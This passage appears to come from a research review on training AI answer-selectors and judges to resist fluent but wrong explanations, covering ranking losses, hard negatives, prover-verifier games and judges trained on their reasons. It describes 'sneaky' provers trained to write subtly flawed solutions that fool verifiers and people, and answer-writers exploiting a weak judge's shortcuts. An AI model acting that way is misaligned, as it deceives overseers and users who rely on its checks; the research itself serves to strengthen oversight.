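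When the correct candidate is also the more fluent one, the fluency weight grows and the weakness gets worse. More training on such pairs pushes the probability in the last column towards zero. Throughout, the selector ranks every training pair correctly, so a test made of similar pairs would show perfect accuracy despite the problem.

As the last row shows, when labels reflect only whether the answer is right, both explanations in a pair can be flawed. If right answers had flawed explanations as often as in Kawabata and Sugawara's StrategyQA data, and wrong answers always did, this would be true of about four in five pairs. Such pairs can't teach the selector to prefer valid explanations, because neither explanation is valid, but they can teach it to prefer fluent ones.

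Cross-entropy would also have fixed the misleading pair. One step on the sum of the two candidates' losses gives weights of 1.27 and −0.76, and a probability of 0.94. The protection therefore comes from including a fluent wrong candidate alongside a clumsy correct one, whichever loss the developer uses.

This linear selector is a simplified illustration. It receives validity as an input, whereas a real selector has to infer whether an explanation is valid, and no ranking loss helps if it can't. A large network also changes its features during training, so training on a pair matched for fluency could still change how the network responds to fluent text, or the network could learn to penalize fluency only in certain kinds of question.

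### Choosing the pairs

This conclusion has some support beyond the toy example. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each response appears in the comparisons. A selector with limited capacity may therefore learn different scores from pairs in which the more fluent explanation is usually correct than from pairs in which it is often wrong.

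Results from Xie and colleagues fit the same pattern. They trained a small reward model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on general preference data, then tested it on RM-Bench, which pairs better and worse responses written in plainer or more elaborate styles. The model chose the better response in 84.6% of the easy pairs, where the better response is more elaborate, and in 59.5% of the pairs where the styles match. In the hard pairs, where the worse response is more elaborate, it chose the better one only 29.5% of the time, well below chance. The training data recorded which response was preferred, so the model may have learned to favour elaborate responses from those preferences.

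A small share of misleading pairs is enough to lower the fluency weight, at least in the two-feature model. At the starting weights, a step on the misleading pair lowers it by 1.46, while a step on the pair with a fluent correct candidate raises it by only 0.12, because the selector already ranks that pair correctly. If the training data mixes the two, the fluency weight falls on average when more than about one pair in 13 is misleading. This is an advantage of a loss that concentrates on errors, but it requires some misleading pairs in the data. Such a loss also gives wrong labels a strong influence, because training treats a correct ranking of a mislabelled pair as an error.

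Pairing also helps when most labels are positive. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in a widely used set of labelled maths solutions are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are. Cross-entropy on such data favours a selector that approves most steps. Pairing removes the imbalance because each pair has one correct and one wrong step. Both steps also follow the same earlier reasoning, so the selector can't tell them apart by their context.

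The most closely matched pairs differ only in the error. *BioPRM* (2026), which trains a model to check biological protocols, uses 10,586 pairs in which one protocol has a single changed field, such as an action or a parameter. It leaves another 788 faulty protocols out of the ranking loss because they lack a strict match. In the two-feature model, these pairs correspond to the row with equal fluency. Training on them neither rewards fluency nor teaches the selector to discount it.

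Close matches also have a drawback, because small differences between candidates produce small changes in the weights. Xie and colleagues found that, among pairs on which a model was about equally wrong, those with more similar internal representations produced weaker updates. A solution with one subtle mistake can look almost identical to the correct one, so the model learns least from the pairs that isolate the mistake.

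To correct this, they divide each pair's influence by the distance between its representations, measured relative to a running average. Across four combinations of model and training data, this raised accuracy on the reasoning part of a standard benchmark by an average of about five points. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 29.5% to only 32.5%. The method seems to improve a selector's ability to detect small errors much more than its resistance to an attractive style.

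### What the loss leaves open

Training that corrects a preference for fluency can create a bias against it. After one step on the misleading pair, the fluency weight is −0.46, so a well-written correct explanation scores lower than a clumsy correct one. The probability that the selector prefers a fluent correct candidate (1, 2) to a plain wrong one (0, 0) falls from 0.95 to 0.69. Training on pairs in which the correct candidate is the fluent one would limit this bias. A test of such a selector should include well-written correct answers as well as persuasive wrong ones.

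The loss also doesn't depend on how high the scores are overall. If a selector adds the same amount to the score of every candidate for a question, the differences between scores stay the same, and so does the loss. The loss therefore gives training no incentive to remove a boost that explanations give to correct and wrong candidates alike. This would include the kind of shift in the acceptance threshold that Cai and colleagues measured in JUPE. Cross-entropy, by contrast, lowers the fluency weight from 1.00 to 0.39 on the pair with equal fluency, because it penalises a high score for the wrong candidate even when the correct one scores higher.

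Raising every candidate's score by the same amount doesn't change which one wins in best-of-N, but it matters when a selector judges a single answer or decides whether any candidate is good enough. Questions with only wrong candidates contribute nothing to the ranking loss, so the selector isn't trained to reject every candidate.

A drop in false positives is also harder to interpret because a ranking loss doesn't fix where scores should fall relative to the cut-off. Agrawal and colleagues reduced the share of wrong steps that a selector accepts from 69.3% to 47.1%, using a ranking loss, difficult wrong steps and a schedule that introduces harder pairs gradually. Some of that reduction could come from lower scores overall. However, best-of-N accuracy also improved, and lowering every score by the same amount can't produce that gain.

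Adding a term to the loss can stop the scores from drifting. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, penalise the square of each score, which keeps scores centred near zero. (In preliminary experiments, they found this loss interchangeable with cross-entropy for the overall course of their training.) But zero doesn't become an acceptance threshold, because when every candidate for a question is wrong, the penalty doesn't push all their scores below it.

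Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, get a threshold by letting the people who label the data reject every response. They treat rejection as an extra option with a fixed score of zero, so the probability of choosing response i is

P_i = exp(s_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(s_j))

The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), the strength of the option to reject everything. Adding a constant to all the responses' scores now changes the probabilities, so the scores have a fixed zero point. A response that scores above zero is more likely to be chosen than the option to reject everything. When a labeller rejects the whole batch, training pushes every score down, so it can also learn from batches with no acceptable response.

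In an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, ordinary best-of-N returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses at N = 32 as at N = 1. A system that could withhold its answer when no response passed the threshold reduced these failures by 70%. Part of that reduction comes from answering less often, and a persuasive wrong answer that scores above zero would still pass.

Developers who have right-or-wrong labels can also combine a ranking loss with a classification loss. *BioPRM* does this, giving the ranking loss a weight of 0.10. The classification loss gives the scores an absolute meaning, while the matched pairs of protocols, identical except for an error, make the model focus on that error.

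## Where the wrong explanations for training come from

A ranking loss can correct a selector's preference for persuasive text only if some of the wrong explanations in the training data are persuasive. A model's ordinary mistakes often aren't, so researchers have looked for more persuasive ones and have even trained one model to mislead another. Some of this work trains models to write answers rather than select them, so it is only indirect evidence about how well a selector resists persuasive wrong answers.

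### Sampled mistakes and mistakes on request

The easiest wrong explanations to collect are the mistakes a model makes when it tries to answer. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on these. They resemble the wrong answers a selector sees in best-of-N, but they aren't chosen for being convincing. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes an experiment that began with a verifier trained only on such mistakes. A second model, trained to mislead this verifier, could easily write wrong solutions that convinced it.

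A developer can also ask a model to argue for a particular answer. *See, Think, Learn* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2025) shows that this can produce false reasoning, using an example from STaR, an earlier method for training answer-writers. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR reveals the correct answer and has the model write reasoning that supports it. One question shows a lizard (figure A) and a polar bear and asks which animal's camouflage suits a sandy desert. Told that the answer was A, the model wrote that the polar bear has camouflage for sandy deserts and concluded that the answer was A. STaR keeps such text for training because the final answer is right. Asking a model to argue for a wrong option produces a distractor. Chung and colleagues obtained their distractors this way, but used them to test models, not to train them.

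Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, trained selectors on Python programs with deliberately inserted bugs. For each coding problem, they took two correct programs and had GPT-4o mini insert a subtle bug into one. They then checked that the altered program was still valid Python but failed at least one test. The median bug changed only about seven characters, so correct and faulty programs should differ little in style, and a selector can't do well by recognising sloppy code.

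But telling a model to mislead does not guarantee that its argument will be persuasive. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answer before accepting or rejecting it. In two stress tests, the second model was told to defend a wrong answer, and the first rejected most of these defences. A model that only follows a prompt gets no feedback about which arguments work, and a judge that already rejects most of the wrong explanations has little left to learn from them.

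### Near misses

Hard negatives are wrong candidates chosen because they are difficult to tell from correct ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE What Fails*, choose them by how closely their reasoning resembles that of a correct solution. CARE, their method, trains an answer-writer that works with images such as charts and geometry diagrams. The model writes eight answers to each question, each with an explanation, and a program checks the final answers. The correct answer with the shortest explanation becomes the anchor. CARE then averages the model's internal states over each explanation to get a vector h, scales it to length one, and measures its distance from the anchor's vector:

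d = 1 − h · h_anchor

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated. Up to four of the nearest wrong answers become the hard negatives, after a step that avoids near-duplicates.

A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.6% on six tests after training with near misses as the wrong answers, compared with about 43.1% when the wrong answers were chosen at random. That gap overstates the value of near misses, because the model trained with random wrong answers did worse than the original model, which scored 45.1%. The full version of CARE scored 4.6 points higher than a standard method that learns from all eight answers.

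CARE uses similarity to choose which wrong answers to train on, but sets the strength of each update from the rewards. With one correct answer and four wrong ones, the correct answer gets a weight of +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5, which CARE halves to −0.25. Xie and colleagues found that a model trained with a ranking loss learns least from pairs with similar internal representations. This seems to conflict with choosing wrong answers by similarity, but CARE does not reduce their weight for being similar.

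When a candidate is wrong, only its final answer affects the training, and the words of its explanation have a weight of zero. CARE therefore does not teach the model what is wrong with a misleading explanation, either. When Wang and colleagues gave those words some weight, accuracy after the same amount of training text was between 46% and 47%, compared with about 50% at zero weight. They think this adds noise, which is plausible because a near miss may contain only one bad step.

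A selector has to learn from the explanation. Developers could use CARE's measure of distance to pick pairs for a ranking loss, but a wrong explanation that resembles a correct one isn't necessarily more persuasive. Most of these wrong explanations are probably about as fluent as the correct one, so training on them would do little to reduce a preference for fluency.

### Explaining why the wrong options fail

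See-Think-Learn, Sharma and colleagues' proposed method, also trains answer-writers on questions about images. The model first answers each multiple-choice question, describing the image and giving its reasoning. For the questions it gets right, it then receives the correct answer and explains why each of the other options is wrong. Training uses both kinds of text, with the correct answer removed from the prompt.

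The explanations of wrong options raised the accuracy of LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 48.3% to 55.9% on language questions and from 64.6% to 67.2% on common-sense questions. Some of the gain may come from the extra training text. A question with four options adds three such explanations to the original one, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same amount of other text. Higher accuracy also doesn't require sound explanations. On natural science questions, STaR reached 53.9% and See-Think-Learn 50.5%, even though STaR's training text includes unsound arguments like the one about the polar bear. Sharma and colleagues attribute STaR's lead there to its larger supply of examples.

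These explanations argue against the wrong options, so they are closer to the reasons a judge might write than to distractors. Training on them gives a model practice in rejecting undefended options, which is easier than rejecting an option backed by a persuasive argument.

### Why the verifier has to move first

Training a model to mislead the selector supplies the feedback that a prompt lacks. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set this up as a game between two neural networks. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. In their game, both networks see a yes-or-no question and the prover sends the verifier a message. The verifier tries to answer correctly, while the prover tries to get a "yes" whatever the truth is. The two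 have the same goal when the true answer is yes and opposite goals when it is no. Their losses are

L_verifier = −log p(true answer | question, message)

L_prover = −log p(yes | question, message)

where p is the probability that the verifier gives.

The outcome depends on which network moves first. Moving means choosing a strategy for all questions (for a neural network, its weights), and the second network adapts to the first one's choice. Suppose the prover moves first and the right answer to half the questions is yes. If its messages let the verifier assign 90% probability to the right answer every time, the prover's loss is 0.11 on the yes questions and 2.30 on the others, an average of 1.20. If its messages contain no information, the verifier can do no better than assigning 50% to each answer, and the prover's loss is 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending useless messages,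 which Anil and colleagues call flooding the zone.

If the verifier moves first, it can commit to a rule that accepts only messages it can check. The prover's best response is then to send a genuine proof whenever one exists, because the verifier will reject anything else. The table shows how the order of events changes the outcome.

| Order | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Prover, then verifier | The prover sends messages without information |
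| Verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy | The verifier adopts a fixed answer and needs no proof |
| Both at once, then the question | A reliable proof system is possible, but the verifier may also ignore the prover |
| Verifier first, with the question revealed later | Every equilibrium is a reliable proof system |

A verifier is reliable if it is complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can convince it of every true "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it of a false "yes". The proof assumes that a rule with both properties is available to the verifier.

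In the experiments, Anil and colleagues alternated updates to the two networks, because computing the true verifier-first solution is expensive. They then tested the result separately. In one task, an image of 10 by 10 red and blue squares contains a small plus sign, and the verifier has to determine its colour while looking at only part of the image. The prover always argues for the same colour and can direct the verifier to a location. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and went on training the prover against it. They also searched directly for messages that would fool it. The verifier still accepted all the true claims and rejected at least 99% of the false ones. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. (The published tables call these rejection rates precision, but a verifier that accepts everything would have a precision above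 zero. The accompanying text calls them specificity, which fits.)

High accuracy during training would not have shown this, because the verifier may have learned to recognise a pattern in the prover's output that happens to accompany false claims. Further training of the prover can remove that pattern.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models solving grade-school maths problems. Their prover writes whole solutions, and its prompt assigns it a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but they should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The prover and verifier both belong to the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier's initial training took about a thousandth as much computation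 as the prover's.

Completeness now requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly and the verifier to give every one of those solutions a score of 1. Soundness requires the verifier to give a score of 0 to any wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. The theory sets two conditions on the prover's reward r(v, q). Here v is the verifier's score, and q is 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't:

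r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

A prover must always earn more for a solution that suits its role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that suit its role, it must earn more for a more convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier moves first, the game has an equilibrium exactly when a complete and sound pair of verifier and helpful prover exists. The main step of the proof is that if the verifier gave any wrong solution a score above 0, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to it, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

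That step requires a prover that can find any solution, so the theorem allows the prover to be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions. The proof also assumes that the verifier makes no errors at equilibrium, which a small network may be unable to achieve. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models produce varying answers to the same problem, can represent only some of these mappings, and may never reach the equilibrium in training. The theorem gives a reason for designing the game this way, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the trained verifier.

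Hammond and Adam-Day found a further limit in the 2021 theory. They prove that without its restrictions on the players' strategies, an equilibrium can be an unreliable proof system, and a reliable proof system may not be an equilibrium. In their version, the verifier can ask questions over several rounds and minimises its worst-case error instead of its average error. The average error can be low even if a prover can always fool the verifier on a few rare problems.

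### Training in rounds

Each round of OpenAI's game begins by training the verifier with a ranking loss on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, drawn from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning, and its solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models restart from their original weights each round, and the verifier always gets the same amount of training, so if it becomes harder to fool from one round to the next, the new training solutions must be the reason.

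The reward that worked best breaks the first condition of the theorem. Kirchner and colleagues calculate each solution's relative score by subtracting the average score of its batch, which contains solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below the average earns −1. One above it earns its relative score if it suits the role, and minus that score if it doesn't. Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions with relative scores of +2 (wrong), +0.5 (correct), −1 (wrong) and −1.5 (correct). Their rewards are 2, −0.5, −1 and −1. The unconvincing wrong solution earns less than the correct one that scored slightly above average, although only the wrong one suits the role.

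A reward that follows the theorem more closely gave worse results. The sneaky prover quickly learned to be wrong but was slower to become convincing, and later rounds did not consistently make the verifier harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell correct solutions from wrong ones by style without checking the maths. To test this, they trained a very small model to predict which role had written a solution. Under the reward closer to the theorem, it could tell the roles apart throughout training. Under the reward that worked, it separated them almost perfectly at the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. Distractors from a specialised generator can therefore make training too easy if they are recognisable as distractors.

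### Whether the verifier became harder to fool

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to write wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones. But the two roles share one set of weights, so the helpful role might have hindered the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers on only the sneaky task, using three different rewards, and counted the training steps each needed to fool the verifier.

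These attacks also took longer in later rounds. After the initial round, none of them succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4 when the verifier had only a thousandth. A longer or different attack might still have worked.

Two of the three attacks succeeded when wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. A verifier can't resist these attacks just by becoming stricter, so resistance to them is better evidence that it can tell correct solutions from wrong ones than a fall in the number of wrong answers it accepts. However, the helpful prover also learns to score highly, so the later attacks had a higher target, which may explain part of the extra training time. The third attack has no such target, since it rewards only a high score and succeeds when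 fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions are correct. It also became harder, which suggests that the verifier did improve.

Kirchner and colleagues also measured best-of-N accuracy on sets in which exactly half of the solutions were correct, and it rose over the rounds. Because the sets were balanced, the rise can't be explained by the prover solving more problems. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round's helpful prover, and those had become easier to check. The wrong solutions were also the helpful prover's own mistakes. For both reasons, the result is weaker evidence about persuasive distractors than the attacks are.

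Training became unstable and produced gibberish when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, a model may be a poor judge of candidates from a copy of itself that has learned to mislead.

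Hammond and Adam-Day ran a test outside maths, using programs. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o mini as the verifier, and both trained over eight rounds. The versions in which the verifier could ask questions over several turns improved accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. But the verifier trained alone learned only from its own correct verdicts, which reinforced an early tendency to reject programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels, its accuracy rose substantially. Much of the 11% gain may therefore reflect that verifier's badly set threshold for accepting programs.

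### What people could check

OpenAI's main aim was to make correct solutions easier for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Training a prover only to get right answers had made its solutions hard to follow, and OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did judging less heavily optimised ones. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds, and by the end they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's.

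The sneaky solutions became harder to catch in later rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then calculates 5 times 9 as 36. One from round 3 multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's age, and arrives at 75 with no arithmetic errors. By GPT-4's ratings, the worst part of a sneaky solution stayed clearly wrong in later rounds, while the rest became sounder.

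People's accuracy on sneaky solutions also fell over the rounds, but in a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Tiredness could have lowered their accuracy in the later rounds, while practice would have raised it, so the real decline could be smaller or larger than the measured one. Unlike the verifier, people did not train against these solutions. A generator that keeps producing subtler errors for a selector may also mislead the people who rely on its text.

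According to OpenAI, the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone. Together with OpenAI's estimate, these figures imply an accuracy of about 40% before training. The loss affects the model that writes the answers, not the selector, so a developer who wants only a robust selector could pair the verifier with a more accurate model. However, the verifier was trained on the helpful prover's clear, regular solutions, and it might do worse on the harder-to-follow ones that training for correctness tends to produce.

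All of these results come from grade-school maths problems with known answers. The game uses those answers to confirm that a sneaky solution is wrong, so it can't run in its current form on problems where nobody knows the right answer. Its labels also mark only whether the final answer is correct, so the verifier isn't trained to reject flawed explanations that reach the right answer.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

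Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its work into a clear solution. Kim and Lee built a version of the game on this idea. They first train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's work so that the verifier can check it, keeping the final answer unchanged. In its sneaky role, the translator instead writes a convincing solution with a wrong answer. It also receives the correct answer for this role, so it no longer has to solve the problem to be sure that its own answer is wrong.

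The solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. A prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, but that comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the ordinary prover started from a model that was right 9.6% of the time and had to learn to solve problems and present solutions clearly at the same time. Unlike the translator, it also had no earlier working to draw on, and Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

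The faithful translator presents the solver's answer whether it is right or wrong. The solver is right 57% of the time, so more than two in five of the translator's polished solutions lead to a wrong answer. Under the reward as published, a convincing version of a wrong answer always earns more than an unconvincing one. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and any version that scores below their average earns −2. A version of a wrong answer that scores above the average earns minus its relative score, and with four versions that reward can't go below about −1.7. Kim and Lee note in their proof that when the solver is wrong, both roles are trying to trick the verifier.

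This could help train a selector. In OpenAI's game, helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier can do well by telling the two kinds apart. Here, many wrong solutions come from the faithful translator and share the style of its correct ones, so that shortcut is less reliable. There is still little evidence that the verifier benefited. The sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing errors in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee report only two rounds, with no attacks by separately trained models and no human checkers.

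## Training judges on the quality of their own reasons

In the prover-verifier games, the verifier returned only a score, so developers could train it only on that score. If an AI judge writes out its reasons before its verdict, developers can also train it on those reasons, favouring ones that find the error in a wrong answer over ones that praise its layout. Several teams have tried this, and their judges chose better answers afterwards, but nearly all the evidence comes from general tests of judging rather than tests on persuasive wrong answers.

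### Why a right verdict is not enough

Developers usually train such a judge with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, point out that the expected reward is then simply the probability of a right verdict:

expected reward = p(right verdict | question, answer A, answer B)

The reward formula does not include the judge's reasons. Two equally accurate judges earn the same reward, even if one checks the calculations and the other prefers whichever answer has more headings. Similarly, answer-only labels do not measure the quality of candidates' explanations.

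A reward based only on verdicts would score o3 and o3-mini equally on the advertisements for Tips, although o3-mini cited only presentation. Wang and colleagues, who published the example, compared the two models on 1,000 such choices. The models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's reasons agreed with those of the human experts almost 50% less.

o3-mini reached the right verdict on poor grounds, which Wang and colleagues call "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to hide goals its developers would not want. Nothing in o3-mini's reasons suggests concealment, so its verdict is closer to a lucky guess than to deception.

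Verdict-only training can make a judge's reasons worse. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered a judge's agreement with human reasons from 25.1% to 21.1%. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of right verdicts whose reasons missed the point. Verdict-only training raised this share from 40.0% to 46.9% for a 14-billion-parameter judge, while its verdict accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. For their 8-billion-parameter judge, however, the share fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

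A judge that reaches right verdicts for bad reasons can still do harm, because a model trained on those verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's shortcuts. Lai and colleagues used two judges with nearly identical accuracy to train copies of the same answer-writer. The answer-writer improved with the judge that had bad reasons for 40.0% of its right verdicts. With the judge that had bad reasons for 59.0%, the answer-writer got worse even as its reward kept rising. The judges may have differed in other ways, so this suggests but doesn't prove that their reasons caused the difference.

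### Con-J: contrasting right and wrong judgments

*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Con-J, which trains a judge on pairs of its own judgments. A 7-billion-parameter model reads a question with two answers and writes eight judgments, each with reasons and a verdict. Training then favours judgments with the right verdict over those with the wrong one. Because all eight may reach the same verdict, the model also writes one judgment after a hint favouring the better answer and another after a hint favouring the worse one, which guarantees a contrasting pair.

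The loss is

L = −log σ( η log[π(j⁺) / π₀(j⁺)] − η log[π(j⁻) / π₀(j⁻)] )

Here j⁺ is the judgment with the right verdict and j⁻ is the one with the wrong verdict. The model in training writes a judgment j with probability π(j), the original model writes it with probability π₀(j), and η is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry ranking loss again, with judgments in place of candidates. A judgment's score depends on how much more likely training has made it.

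On creative tasks, Con-J picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time, compared with 69.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. On maths and code, the two were statistically indistinguishable. Training the judge only to imitate judgments with right verdicts, without contrasting them with judgments that had wrong ones, left its maths accuracy at 64.2%, barely above the untrained model's 63.4%, while Con-J reached 85.0%.

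A version of Con-J that gave only verdicts did about as well on ordinary tests, so the written reasons contributed little to this accuracy. The reasons did help when the training data was misleading. In one experiment on maths questions, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the correct answers in the training data by rephrasing them and adding the rephrased text at the end. A judge trained on this data can learn to prefer longer answers. When every training pair had this bias, Con-J chose the correct answer in 58.7% of test pairs where that answer was the shorter one, compared with 47.1% for the version without reasons.

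That is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether a judge resists a wrong answer with a misleading advantage. But the only advantage was length, because the added text contained no new argument. The test also concerns a bias that the judge could learn from its training data, whereas a persuasive explanation might sway even a judge trained on data without that bias.

Con-J's training pairs never contrast good and bad reasons for the same verdict, so training treats a right verdict with poor reasons as a success. After training, human annotators rated the correctness of its reasons at 3.47 out of 5, up from 2.95, but the reasons supported the verdict slightly less often. Con-J sometimes criticised both answers, or praised "the answer" without saying which. When GPT-4o rated the match between reasons and verdict as poor, Con-J's verdicts were right only 59.9% of the time.

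A small pilot suggested that training on better reasons would make judges more accurate. Ye and colleagues took judgments with correct verdicts and sorted them by how highly GPT-4o rated their reasons. They then trained one judge on 3,181 pairs with highly rated reasons and another on the same number with lower-rated ones. The first chose correctly 67.6% of the time and the second 64.3%. But the two groups came from different questions. Highly rated reasons may be more common on questions with clearer answers, and such questions could also make better training data.

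### Rewarding agreement with reference reasons

RationaleRM, published by Wang and colleagues in February 2026, rewards a judge directly for its reasons. It uses HelpSteer3, a collection of paired responses in which human experts explained their preferences. A language model breaks each expert's comments into separate points, such as "response A exceeds the character limit". The judge in training must list its reasons in order of importance, and another model matches them one to one with the expert's points. Vague reasons don't count as matches.

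The reward for the reasons is their average precision:

R_reasons = (1/H) Σ_k P(k) × m(k)

H is the number of points the expert made, m(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose the expert made four points. A judge whose first and third reasons match earns (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match, it earns (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. The judge therefore does better by putting the important points first.

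RationaleRM multiplies this by the verdict reward, which is 1 or 0. A judge therefore gets no reward for good reasons followed by a wrong verdict, or for a right verdict with no matching reasons. When Wang and colleagues left out the verdict reward, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

Their larger judge, which has 30 billion parameters, scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, two collections of paired answers. The same model trained only on verdicts scored 84.9% and 75.7%. A 14-billion-parameter judge gained more, rising from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench and from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench. The larger judge's gain on JudgeBench was 22 more correct choices out of 350. Twelve were on knowledge questions, none on maths, and eight on coding, where HelpSteer3 provides relevant training data.

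On the same kind of comparisons as the training data, agreement with human reasons rose from 25% before training to 37%. On creative writing, with a different group of annotators, it rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. Verdict-only training lowered it to 16.8%, so RationaleRM may be better at preventing this decline than at teaching judgement that carries over to new subjects.

R-Align, also from February 2026, uses a simpler reward. The reward is 1 if the judge's verdict is right and a second model finds that its reasons capture the main point of a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it merges the human reviewers' comments. For data without comments, it is told which response is better and explains why.

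After R-Align training, 29.2% of the 14-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts had bad reasons, compared with 46.9% after verdict-only training. Its accuracy was 76.3% instead of 75.5%. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the share of correct verdicts with bad reasons fell by ten percentage points, while accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points. REPS similarly improved the explanations that verifiers chose without adding many right answers. When the 14-billion-parameter judge's verdicts were used as rewards to train an answer-writer, the answer-writer averaged 61.7% on eight tests with the R-Align judge and 59.4% with the verdict-only judge.

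### DeCert: scoring reasons without a reference

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published DeCert, a method that needs no reference reasons. It treats a judge's reasons as an argument for the verdict and gives them three scores between 0 and 1.

- **Soundness** measures whether the claims are true and follow from one another. A conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
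- **Coverage** measures whether the reasons address what matters. A separate model, GPT-4o mini, reads the question and both answers, but not the judge's reasons, and lists up to six issues that should decide the choice. Coverage is the share of these that sound claims address, weighted by importance.
- **Decision support** measures whether the sound claims are enough to justify the verdict.

Decision support counts any criterion the judge leaves out against the judge's choice. For code and science questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose the judge chooses answer A and establishes only that A is more correct and follows the instructions better. Those two criteria add 0.65 and the two it didn't discuss subtract 0.35, which leaves a margin of 0.30. The score is (1 + 0.30)/2, or 0.65.

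The overall quality is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours, while answer B makes a unit conversion mistake and gives about five minutes. Two judgments choose A. The first identifies the mistake and scores 0.98. The second describes five minutes as "factually correct" and gives A's more standard presentation as the reason for choosing it. Its decision support is perfect, but its soundness is 0.23 and its coverage 0.50, so its overall quality is only 0.49.

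DeCert uses these scores to build training pairs from eight judgments on each question, three written by GPT-4o and five by Qwen3-8B. If some verdicts are right and others wrong, it pairs the best judgment with the worst, and a right verdict always ranks above a wrong one. If all the verdicts are right, it pairs the judgment with the best reasons and the one with the worst, but only if the quality of those reasons differs by more than 0.25. Con-J would have no natural contrast between right and wrong verdicts in such a case. About 3,000 of DeCert's 8,000 pairs come from questions where all the verdicts are right. DeCert trains on its pairs with the same type of loss as Con-J.

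To test the method, Sun and colleagues trained two versions of each of two 8-billion-parameter models, one with DeCert and one with verdict-only training on data from the same source. The table gives the results, including JudgeBench results overall and for each of its four parts.

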